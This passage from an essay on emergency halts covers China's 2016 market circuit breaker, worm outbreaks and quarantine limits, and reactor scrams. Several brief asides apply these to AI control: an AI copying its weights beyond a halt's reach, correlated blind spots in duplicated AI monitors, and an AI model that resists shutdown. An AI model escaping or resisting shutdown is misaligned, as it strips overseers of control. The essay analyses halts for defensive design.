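Waiting is cheaper as long as q is below 25 per cent. With the index down 3 per cent, the trader might put q at 5 per cent and wait, at an expected cost of 2,400 yuan. With the index down 6 per cent and q at 50 per cent, waiting costs 6,000 yuan on average, so the trader sells everything now. Thousands of others are making the same calculation. Their sales push the index down and raise q, so traders who would have tolerated a somewhat higher risk sell too. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare such episodes to bank runs, in which depositors also rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to.

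By the same arithmetic, the incentive to rush depends heavily on the restart rule. If the market reopened after 15 minutes, being caught with the shares might cost only 1,500 yuan. The expected cost of waiting would then be 2,000 + 500q, which is below 4,000 for any value of q, so the trader would never rush. On this reasoning, the 5 per cent threshold should have given traders little reason to rush by itself, and the day-long closure just beyond it was the bigger problem.

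Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived a magnet effect without assuming that anybody is forced to sell. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about future dividends. The optimists borrow money to hold more shares, which is safe only while the market is open and they can sell some shares whenever the price falls. Once the market shuts they cannot sell, and a bad enough piece of news could bankrupt them. So the optimists must have repaid their debts by the moment of closure, and the price has to drop until the pessimists are willing to buy the shares. Because the optimists know this, they start cutting their debts as the price approaches the threshold.

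In normal trading, the model's price is the wealth-weighted average of the two groups' valuations. If optimists value a share at 100, pessimists value it at 90, and pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the price is about 99. When the breaker closes the market, the price falls to the pessimists' 90, a drop of about 9. If pessimists owned half the wealth, the price would start at 95 and fall by only 5. This explains the paper's surprising result that a breaker adds more volatility when pessimists own less of the wealth.

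The model also predicts that a breaker lowers prices throughout the day and that volatility climbs steeply near the threshold. In the published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), trading volume also spikes near the threshold, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The one calming effect in the 2017 model is that very wide daily price ranges become rarer, almost mechanically, because trading stops.

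Chen and colleagues therefore warn that a breaker changes how people trade, so a regulator who counts how often prices fell 5 per cent in years without one will underestimate how often a 5 per cent breaker would trip. GlobalCapital used this kind of count to argue for the Chinese thresholds.

### Testing for the effect

In their published paper, Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on trades in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility, volume and the skew towards large falls increased as the market approached a threshold, and that volatility rose faster the closer it got. This fits the model, but markets that have already fallen a long way tend to be volatile even without a circuit breaker.

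Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in the Chinese futures market, comparing 2,700 minutes of trading in late December 2015 with 624 minutes under the new rule. They tested for three possible forms of it and found only one. The futures price did not become more likely to fall as the index neared the 5 per cent threshold. Even within one percentage point of it, the price fell in only about half of the minutes. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly near the threshold either. But jumps, meaning sudden moves too large for the volatility at the time, became more frequent. There were 10 under the rule (1.6 per cent of minutes) and 13 before it (0.48 per cent), and those under the rule were more than twice as large on average. Each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points.

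As a control, the study used an earlier period without a breaker, when the index moved far enough that it would have tripped one. Closeness to the hypothetical threshold did not predict jumps in that period, which answers the objection about falling markets better than the American data do. Still, ten jumps are very few for a statistical model with 15 explanatory variables, and the result was not significant for one of the three futures contracts. The study also excluded all trading after each day's first halt, so its results don't cover the minutes between the 5 and 7 per cent thresholds, when the rush seems to have been worst.

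Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, found that tripping China's circuit breaker significantly increased the volatility of the CSI 300. In their theoretical model, a breaker calms a market after a mild shock but amplifies a severe shock, which is the kind breakers are meant for.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Two of the 33 examined China's market-wide breaker using minute-by-minute or similar data from 2016 and reached opposite conclusions. Only two of the five studies of futures found the effect, compared with 19 of the other 28. This may be because a trader locked out of one futures contract can often use a close substitute, and so has less need to hurry. Prices of US Treasury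 bond futures between 1980 and 1987 even tended to turn back slightly as they neared the limit.

Many of these studies concern limits on individual shares, and a trader who can't sell one company's shares is in less trouble than one who can't sell anything. The length of the halt may matter too. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief trading interruptions on two large European exchanges, and the survey lists it among the studies that found no magnet effect. The worked example would suggest the same result for a halt that ends quickly.

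In a laboratory, experimenters can run the same market with and without a breaker. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001), in *An experimental study of circuit breakers*, ran nine markets under three regimes: a possible closure, a possible temporary halt, and no interruption. Participants facing a closure traded earlier, but prices strayed no further from the asset's true value than they did without a breaker. The evidence that people rush to trade before a breaker trips is therefore stronger than the evidence that their rushing moves prices enough to trip it.

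### Other causes, and the end of the rule

Factors other than the breaker could have pushed prices down in January 2016. Sweeney and Shen (2016) reported on Monday, in *China stocks tank, triggers circuit breaker*, that the day's collapse followed weak economic data. DW's *China shares trade suspended* (2016) attributed Thursday's fall to renewed fears about growth. The yuan had dropped to a five-year low, and a ban on share sales by major shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, so investors could expect a wave of selling at the end of the week. Jian and colleagues write that there was no major economic news while the rule was in force, which is hard to reconcile with the press reports. If they are wrong, bad news rather than the rule may explain some of the difference they measured between December and January.

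The breaker probably didn't start either fall. On Thursday the index opened already more than halfway to the first threshold. The case against the rule is much stronger for the period after each halt, when the threat of a day-long closure gave anyone who might need cash a reason to sell at once. The speed of the final falls and the broker's account of Monday both suggest that traders rushed to sell. The Chinese breaker very likely hastened the event it was meant to stop, as a badly set breaker can.

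Hui Chen, the first author of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, told Vereckey that China should have wider thresholds than the United States because its market is normally more volatile. He also wanted regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading and not rely on the price alone. According to Sifat and Mohamad, Subrahmanyam suggested in a 1997 paper that the regulator decide on halts with some randomness, so that traders cannot plan around a known threshold. That would weaken the magnet effect, but it would also lose the predictability that the Brady task force had wanted from planned halts.

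The CSRC announced on the night of Thursday 7 January that it would suspend the breaker from the next morning, according to Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Suspends Circuit Breaker* (2016). The regulator had taken almost four months to go from public consultation to launch, and it withdrew the breaker within a week. Sifat and Mohamad found no other exchange that had deliberately abandoned a circuit breaker already in use.

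## Computer worms that spread faster than people can react

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Stock exchanges can halt trading because they run the computers that match orders, but a worm runs on thousands of machines with different owners, so no one has that kind of control over it. Researchers can, however, count the traffic that every copy has to send across networks, so worms are the best-measured case of software acting faster than people can stop it.

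### Slammer's ten minutes

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer or Sapphire began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many owners had not installed it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept some copies from contacting the networks the researchers were monitoring.

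The best data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin. Unused networks receive little other traffic, so the researchers could count the worm's packets there and use the count to estimate its traffic across the whole internet. Even this recording stopped after two minutes and 40 seconds.

The number of machines infected by Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. Code Red had to open a connection to each machine it tried and wait for a reply. Slammer fit in one small packet and needed no reply, so each copy could send packets as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average.

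*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a longer account by the same team, reports that Slammer did its damage through its traffic alone. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. The traffic led airlines to cancel flights and disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Washington state.

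Slammer's growth slowed without human intervention. It picked addresses at random, so it wasted more of its attempts as fewer uninfected machines remained. Its own traffic also slowed its spread. After about three minutes its copies were sending more than 55 million packets a second in total, and new copies had to share clogged connections with old ones. Some networks shut down under the load.

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's packets. But with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, an hour allows about 424 doublings, which is growth by a factor of about 10^127 under the formula 2^(D/T). The worm ran out of targets long before that, because going from one machine to 75,000 takes only about 16 doublings, or two minutes and 20 seconds at the initial pace. A halt would have had to take effect in under two minutes to hold Slammer to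 a tenth of its targets. By comparison, Code Red would have grown about threefold during an hour's delay.

The blocking came too late to limit the spread, even though Slammer was unusually easy to block. Its packets were easy to recognise, and they all went to a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few important services used. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did. They also describe a worse case, in which a worm stops sending packets once it has infected every machine it can. People would then need hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines.

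### How fast and how widely a quarantine must act

Repairing machines during an outbreak is too slow to help. After Code Red, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands still had not done so after six weeks. In the 2003 conference paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues therefore studied containment, which means blocking traffic between infected and uninfected machines. They worked out how good any containment system would have to be, but did not design one.

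Their simulated worm resembled Code Red. There were 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second. The researchers judged each defence by how many machines were infected after 24 hours, since they thought specialists would need at least that long to start cleaning up. Chance matters a good deal in the first minutes, when a few lucky hits give a worm a head start. After four hours with no defence, the average simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines, but 5 per cent of the worms had infected more than 80 per cent. The researchers ran each set-up at least 100 times and used the infection level that only the worst 5 per cent of runs exceeded, because a defence built for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

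The simulation compared two ways of containing a worm. Address blacklisting blocks everything sent by a machine known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains a recognisable piece of the worm. The simulation assumed that every machine on the internet responded to each infection after a fixed reaction time, which covered detecting the infection, sending out the warning and switching on the block.

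Blacklisting held the worm to 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. About one address in 12,000 was vulnerable, so an infected machine trying 10 a second needed about 20 minutes to find a victim. If the defence cuts machines off sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. A slower defence lets the outbreak keep growing, because every newly infected machine also has 20 minutes or more to spread the worm. Content filtering needed a reaction within two hours, a longer limit because one description of the worm stops all its copies at once, including those on machines that nobody has identified.

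Faster worms leave much less time to react. The first row of the table shows the reaction time needed to hold the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines, and the other rows use a limit of 10 per cent. The doubling times and the blacklisting figure in the last row are estimates from the simulation's settings.

| Addresses tried per second | Doubling time | Blacklisting must react within | Content filtering must react within |
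|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 seconds | under 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

The last row closely matches Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds. Content filtering also depends on every copy of a worm looking alike. If a worm rewrites its own code as it spreads, each copy may need a separate description, in which case filtering works no better than blacklisting.

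All these figures assume that the whole internet takes part. To test partial participation, Moore and colleagues placed 338,652 computers that Code Red had infected on a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001. They gave the defence two hours to react, which had been enough in the ideal case. When three quarters of all networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still infected more than 25 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Filtering worked much better at the largest internet providers, which also carry other networks' traffic. Filters at the 40 largest were enough to keep the infection below 5 per cent.

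Even the 100 largest providers could not keep the infection below 18 per cent against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, however fast they reacted. Their filters covered 98.9 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines, and the worm kept spreading through the rest. If the open routes were spread evenly, a worm that normally doubled every 83 seconds would still double about every two hours. Even if every network had joined, 0.7 per cent of the routes would have stayed open, presumably those between machines inside the same network.

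Therefore, if a process can copy itself, halting it quickly in some places cannot make up for missing it in others. The same would be true of an AI system that could copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to data centres that the halt could not reach.

### A speed limit on new connections

Both kinds of quarantine require knowing either which machines are infected or what the worm looks like. In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories proposed a defence that requires neither. His paper, *Throttling Viruses*, starts from the observation that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an ordinary machine makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently.

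*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes the working version of the throttle, a program that keeps a list of the last five machines its host has contacted. Connections to those five go through at once. Connections to any other machine join a queue, from which the throttle releases one per second. In normal use the queue never holds more than a handful of connections, but a worm fills it quickly. When 100 are waiting, the throttle blocks all new connections.

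If a worm attempts r new connections a second, the queue grows by r − 1 each second and reaches 100 after 100/(r − 1) seconds. That gives 100 seconds for a worm making two attempts a second and 5.3 seconds for one making 20. The times measured in the laboratory were 106 and 5.4 seconds. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. It stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any connection got out. A faster worm leaves people less time to react, but it also trips the throttle sooner, much as a large fault makes the magnet in a household breaker open the switch at once.

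Even without the cut-off at 100, the speed limit gives people more time to respond. Moore and colleagues thought that a throttle on every machine could slow a worm by up to ten times, though it would still grow exponentially. That estimate fits a worm like Code Red, which would have dropped from 10 attempts a second to one. Slammer would have dropped from about 4,000 attempts a second to one, and its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to more than nine hours, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough.

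The throttle disrupted normal users very little. In *Virus Throttling*, Williamson, Twycross and colleagues put it on three people's machines for two months. Of more than 80,000 connections, 97.8 per cent went through with no delay. The longest wait was five seconds, which happened once, and the users noticed nothing. Because the throttle delays a suspicious connection rather than refusing it, a small mistake holds up a normal connection for only a second or two. Three users is a tiny trial, though. Web pages now often load material from dozens of servers, so a modern throttle would need looser limits. The researchers also accepted that they could not throttle machines that always behave like infected ones, such as web crawlers, which contact many new addresses at high speed.

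A worm can also get past the throttle by spreading slowly, at one new connection a second or less. Williamson and colleagues left slow worms to other defences, which is reasonable if someone is looking for them. They worried more about malicious code that switches the throttle off, as some viruses at the time already did with other security software. A throttle inside the infected machine is not independent of the code it has to stop. They suggested hiding the throttle better or, more convincingly, moving it from the machine into the network.

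Partial coverage weakened the throttle as much as it had weakened the simulated quarantines. In the laboratory, Nimda took about 20 minutes to infect a network of 16 unprotected machines. Throttles on four or eight of them did not slow it at all. With throttles on 12, it had reached only about half the machines after 20 minutes, but it kept spreading for the next hour. It failed to spread only when all 16 had throttles. Throttling half the machines did cut the worm's traffic by more than half, and traffic had been Slammer's main harm.

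Williamson and colleagues called the throttle an altruistic idea because it keeps a machine from passing on a worm but not from catching one. An owner who installs a throttle mainly protects other people, so few owners have much reason to install one before others do.

Hewlett-Packard was still working on a commercial version in 2004. According to the Associated Press' *HP Works On Software To Slow Computer Worms* (2004), the software would have limited a computer to 50 new connections a minute. It would not have removed the worm, so an administrator would still have had to clean the machine before letting it back on the network.

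### The accidental halt of WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May 2017 and was soon disrupting hospitals across Britain. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in Britain who writes as MalwareTech, stopped most of the damage that afternoon without knowing it. He gives his account in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

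Hutchins was on holiday and came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. British time, five and a half hours after the attack began. He ran a copy of the worm in an isolated test system and saw it try to contact a web address that nobody had registered. He registered it, which cost £8.50 according to TechCentral. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, because infected machines often contact them for instructions, and whoever owns the address can count the machines and warn their owners.

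WannaCry used the address differently. The worm shut itself down if it got a response from the address and encrypted the files if it didn't. So once the address went live, new copies of the worm stopped before doing any harm. Another researcher asked Hutchins for a sample and then could not get it to run, which puzzled them both. That evening an employee studied the code and told Hutchins that registering the address had triggered the encryption. A different researcher had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins settled the matter by running the worm first with the address reachable and then with it blocked. The worm encrypted his test files only when the address was blocked.

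Hutchins thought the check was more likely a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis than a kill switch, though some people assumed WannaCry's makers had included it in case something went wrong. Some test systems answer every request, even for addresses that do not exist, so an answer from an unregistered address would indicate that the worm was running in a test system. If he was right, registering the address made every infected machine look like one of these systems.

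This was a poor design for a circuit breaker because the worm continued by default. It stayed harmless only while it could reach the address, so the encryption would have resumed if Hutchins's servers had failed, and they came close to their maximum load that afternoon. A company that blocked the unfamiliar address as a precaution would have exposed its own machines.

Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. By Monday 15 May, three days after the first halt, a new version was circulating with a different address. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes how the security company registered that address too and saw about one infected machine a second contact it. Registering the address halted the new version because it still had the check.

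The halt still prevented a great deal of damage. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Hutchins cites estimates that WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. He adds that the worm never stopped spreading and is still visible in internet traffic.

### ChainDrop, August 2026

A more recent worm spread through npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. On 4 August 2026 attackers took over the account of the programmer who maintains keyv, a widely used package. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the worm stole passwords and access keys from machines that installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages.

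The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, puts the first infected release at 09:35 UTC. According to the security company StepSecurity, the worm had spread by itself to 433 more packages by 13:20. If the number grew exponentially from one, it doubled about every 26 minutes, somewhat faster than Code Red. At that pace, a halt within the first hour would have kept the count to about five packages.

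The next morning, an official Swedish notice, CERT-SE's *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), advised organisations not to install or update npm packages until the packages' owners had confirmed that their releases were clean. This was a sensible manual halt with a clear restart rule, but it came some 20 hours after the worm had reached those 433 packages. It is hard to say when anyone contained the attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) still described it as active on 6 August, when the number of infected versions had passed 1,300.

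The response was slow partly because the infected packages looked genuine. The worm published them through the maintainers' own systems, which attached valid cryptographic signatures, according to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*. Since a signature shows which system published a package but not whether a thief was using that system, a circuit breaker that checked for missing or faulty signatures would not have tripped.

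ChainDrop's makers had also prepared for attempts to stop it. The obvious first step after such a theft is to cancel the stolen access key, but StepSecurity warned that the worm left behind a small program, in effect a dead-man's switch, that monitored the key and launched a further attack if the owner cancelled it. Owners had to find and remove this program before cancelling the key, which slowed their response.

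Even a known worm can come back. In *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Woollacott (2026) reported in September that researchers had found a worm from the same family in four new npm releases. They had already documented this worm, but when it reappeared after 111 days, it still got past the registry's malware scanning.

### Cutting off a machine before anyone investigates

Inside a company, most of the response delay comes from people. An alarm typically passes from an analyst to an incident team and then to whoever has the authority to disconnect systems, which in many organisations takes days. Hutchins cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 attackers took 29 minutes on average, and 27 seconds at the fastest, to reach another machine or gain higher privileges after entering the first machine.

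MalwareTech recommends that security software disconnect a machine and lock the user's account as soon as it raises an alarm that ordinary work almost never sets off, such as one for a program copying stored passwords out of memory. People can investigate afterwards. Most security products can already do this, but companies leave it switched off because they don't want to interrupt anyone's work.

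Suppose that wrongly disconnecting an employee costs $500 in lost work, and that ransomware across the whole network costs $5 million. The threshold from the first section, F/(F + M), is then about one in 10,000, so disconnecting is the better choice whenever the chance of a real attack is higher than that. The threshold is so low because disconnecting affects only one employee and is easy to reverse.

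Some security firms propose replacing human analysts with AI. Hutchins estimates that a leading language model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to read attack data as long as his own article. That is fast enough to stop an average human intruder, provided the model is right and can disconnect the machine itself. But a worm like Slammer would grow fivefold in 20 seconds and, at its initial pace, would run out of targets in about two minutes.

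## Emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors

A nuclear chain reaction spreads much like a computer worm, because each event sets off more of the same kind, and it can double hundreds of times faster than Slammer did. Yet operators routinely shut reactors down in seconds. Unlike the people who fought Slammer, they have the whole reaction inside one vessel, and their shutdown trigger can measure the danger directly by counting the neutrons that drive it.

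### The multiplication factor

When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the main fuel in most reactors, the atom can split. This fission releases heat and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of them escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical, meaning the reaction continues at a steady rate. If k is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

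Operators adjust k with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as boron or cadmium. Pushing a rod in lowers k, and pulling it out raises k. Engineers use the term reactivity for how far k is above or below 1, so anything that raises k adds reactivity.

### Rods that fall when the power fails

An emergency shutdown, or scram, sends all the rods into the core at once and takes k well below 1. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. To scram the reactor, the protection system cuts the current and the rods drop, typically in two or three seconds. A power cut or a broken cable has the same effect. In boiling water reactors the rods enter from below, so a loss of current instead releases stored pressure that drives them upwards. Both designs are fail-safe, but this causes some false trips.

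The protection system acts when a measurement such as the neutron count, the pressure or the flow of cooling water passes a limit. Many plants use four sensors for each measurement and shut down the reactor when any two detect that the limit has been passed. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger. The system as a whole then gives a false alarm about once in 1,700 cases and misses a real danger about once in 250,000. Both kinds of error become rarer, whereas moving a single sensor's threshold makes one rarer and the other more common. But this only works if the sensors fail independently, and four copies of the same AI monitor would probably miss mostly the same dangers.

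A false trip can be expensive because of xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons. It builds up for several hours after a shutdown from full power and can keep k below 1 for a day or more, even if the operators withdraw all the control rods.

### Why there is time to act

In a water-cooled reactor, a new neutron typically takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause another fission. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a reactor with k at 1.001 would go through 10,000 generations in a second, and its power would grow about 22,000-fold.

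About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear late, which slows the chain reaction. Fragments of the split atoms release these neutrons after about 13 seconds on average. Averaged over all neutrons, the time between generations becomes roughly 0.0065 × 13, or 0.085 seconds, which is 850 times longer than it would be without the delay. With k at 1.001, the power then doubles in about a minute.

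The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them to keep going. Once k reaches about 1.0065, the other 99.35 per cent of the neutrons are enough to sustain the reaction on their own, a state physicists call prompt critical. The figures below are rough estimates, and the last column assumes that only the rods affect k.

| State of the reactor | Doubling time | Growth in 2 seconds, before the rods are in |
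|---|---|---|
| k = 1.001, if no neutrons were delayed | 0.07 seconds | 480 million times |
| k = 1.001, with delayed neutrons | 1 minute | 1.02 times |
| k = 1.01, with delayed neutrons | 0.02 seconds | 10^30 times |

A scram is therefore fast enough only because operators keep k below the limit. If k exceeds it, physical feedback in the reactor has to end the surge in power. In most designs, hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons and boiling removes water that the reaction needs, so k falls as the power rises.

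### Chicago, 2 December 1942

The first reactor was a pile of graphite blocks and uranium under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It had no cooling system or radiation shield. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who led the experiment, had calculated that it would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers.

The pile had several means of shutdown. George Weil moved the last control rod by hand. An automatic rod would enter if the reaction passed a set level, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. If that failed, Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut a rope and release another rod. Three more men waited on a platform above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution over it, because, as *Assembly for the Test* explains, nobody wanted to rely entirely on mechanical rods in a new kind of experiment. The backups used electricity,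 gravity and chemistry, so one fault was unlikely to disable them all. Any one of the pile's cadmium rods could take it below critical, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the atomic bomb project.

According to a history from Argonne, the national laboratory that grew out of the project, "scram" is short for "safety control rod ax-man", which referred to Hilberry. This is probably a legend. Members of the team remembered their colleague Volney Wilson joking that after pressing the emergency button they would "scram out of here".

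At 11:30 that morning an emergency rod crashed into the pile and shut it down while it was still below critical, because someone had set the trip level too low. Fermi sent everyone to lunch, and they resumed at two o'clock. At 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled the last rod out another foot and k reached 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before Fermi stopped the reaction. Without delayed neutrons the same growth would have taken about 16 seconds.

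### The pile as a picture of self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, retold this story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) to argue that a regular, repetitive process can change its behaviour abruptly. One more layer of bricks can raise a pile's k from 0.9994 to 1.0006, so that a reaction that would have levelled off keeps growing. He compared this to recursive self-improvement, which might have a similar threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, progress peters out, but if it leads to slightly more than one, progress sustains itself.

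Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because each fission is much like the last, while an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to invent a new one each time, so he didn't expect smooth growth at a calculable rate. Commenters objected that Fermi had a detailed physical model and had stated his predictions in advance, while Yudkowsky had offered no such model of AI. The objection is sound, because the story shows only that a threshold is possible. It gives no reason to think that AI has one and doesn't indicate where it would be.

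A more important difference for a circuit breaker is that each round of AI self-improvement could change k for the next. It could raise k by making the AI a better researcher, or lower it by using up the easy improvements. Fermi's team set k from outside, with bricks and rods, and at such low power the neutrons had almost no effect on it. No one knows whether AI research also contains a slow step, such as long training runs or chip manufacturing, that would hold back the rest as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. This question is part of the dispute about takeoff speeds.

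Yudkowsky wrote about the pile again in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The supplement lists safety measures that the pile lacked, such as inspectors and a containment building. It credits the good outcome to Fermi's understanding and adds that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. Fermi's calculations did matter most, because he knew from them to stop far short of prompt critical. If some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02, the supplement says, no human could have reacted in time. But it mentions emergency cadmium only in passing and leaves out the automatic rod and the axe, which were there in case Fermi was slightly wrong. It also says that a reactor 0.65 per cent past critical "explodes". A power surge beyond that point can wreck a reactor, but it is not a nuclear explosion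 like a bomb's, and in some designs the heating stops the surge before it does that damage.

### Chernobyl's shutdown button

On 26 April 1986 an operator at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button of Unit 4, and within about ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), revised an earlier account that put almost all the blame on the operators. It also reprints the findings of a Soviet commission.

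The staff were testing whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could briefly run the cooling pumps as a safety backup. The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. But its power fell almost to zero during preparations, and xenon was absorbing neutrons, so the operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it again. They reached only 200 megawatts and ran the test anyway.

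| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:28 | Power drops from about 500 to 30 megawatts |
| 01:03 | Power steadies at 200 megawatts |
| 01:23:04 | Test begins |
| 01:23:40 | Operator presses the shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Power passes 530 megawatts and alarms sound |
| 01:23:49 | Alarm indicates a burst fuel channel; the rod drives lose power |
| 01:24 | Operating log records severe shocks and rods stuck partway |

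The rods had a dangerous flaw that at first added reactivity at the bottom of the core when they were lowered from the fully raised position. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced this water before the absorber could reach the bottom. Full insertion took 18 seconds. In this type of reactor, boiling could also add reactivity, so a rise in power produced steam and the steam raised the power further. Calculations indicate that the power grew by a factor of several tens in about five seconds.

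The Soviet commission named the button press as the event that started the accident, but it found nothing in the records before 01:23:40 that called for a shutdown and couldn't establish why the operator pressed the button. The IAEA advisers said only that the control rods were "probably" decisive, because the flow of cooling water was already falling and a pump failure or a burst pipe could also have destroyed a reactor in that condition. They thought it hardly mattered which fault came first. That seems right for anyone designing a shutdown mechanism, because this one could no longer be trusted, whatever the reason for using it. The commission suspected that the reactor had been in this condition since about half past midnight, nearly an hour before the button press.

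An automatic trip might not have helped either. The operators had blocked one that would have scrammed the reactor when the turbine shut off. According to the earlier account, this trip would have saved the plant. But it would have inserted the same rods into a core in nearly the same condition, only 36 seconds sooner, and the advisers concluded that it might simply have destroyed the reactor earlier.

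Physicists had discovered the flaw in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer told other plants that he would restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the restriction never came into force. According to the IAEA advisers, people widely believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never arise.

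Trying the shutdown button under ordinary conditions would have been reassuring. Later calculations showed that the button's effect depended on the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber in the core. With a margin of 30 rods, the shutdown reduced reactivity strongly. With 15, the permitted minimum, it acted weakly for the first six seconds. With seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Unit 4 had a margin of about eight. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the margin was 50 metres from their desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and had become unreliable during the test.

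So a shutdown mechanism has to be tested under the conditions in which it will be needed, which are usually abnormal. A company that tests its shutdown procedure only on a well-behaved AI model learns little about whether the procedure would stop one that resists. Chernobyl's shutdown system also wasn't independent of its routine power controls. The operators used the same rods to adjust the reactor's power and to stop it in an emergency, so they kept the reaction going by pulling out rods that they would need for an emergency shutdown.

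The designers had also worried about false trips. Their documents show that they rejected rapid shutdown for most emergencies because the sudden loss of a large plant would disturb the electricity grid, and planned a controlled reduction in power instead. After the accident, Soviet engineers redesigned the rods and cut the insertion time to 12 seconds. They also added a separate set of 24 fast rods that takes effect in under 2.5 seconds, doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods and banned steady operation below 700 megawatts.

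### Fukushima's decay heat

The scram at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, worked, but the reactors still melted down. When an earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, three of the plant's six reactors were running, and the protection system shut down all three almost at once.

A scram stops fission but not the radioactive decay of the fragments that fission has produced. The decay heat starts at about 7 per cent of the reactor's power before the scram and falls slowly. The table gives approximate figures for Unit 1, the smallest of the three running reactors.

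| Time | Share of full power | Heat in Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scram | 100% | 1,380 megawatts |
| Just after | 7% | 97 megawatts |
| One hour later | 1.5% | 21 megawatts |
| One day later | 0.5% | 7 megawatts |

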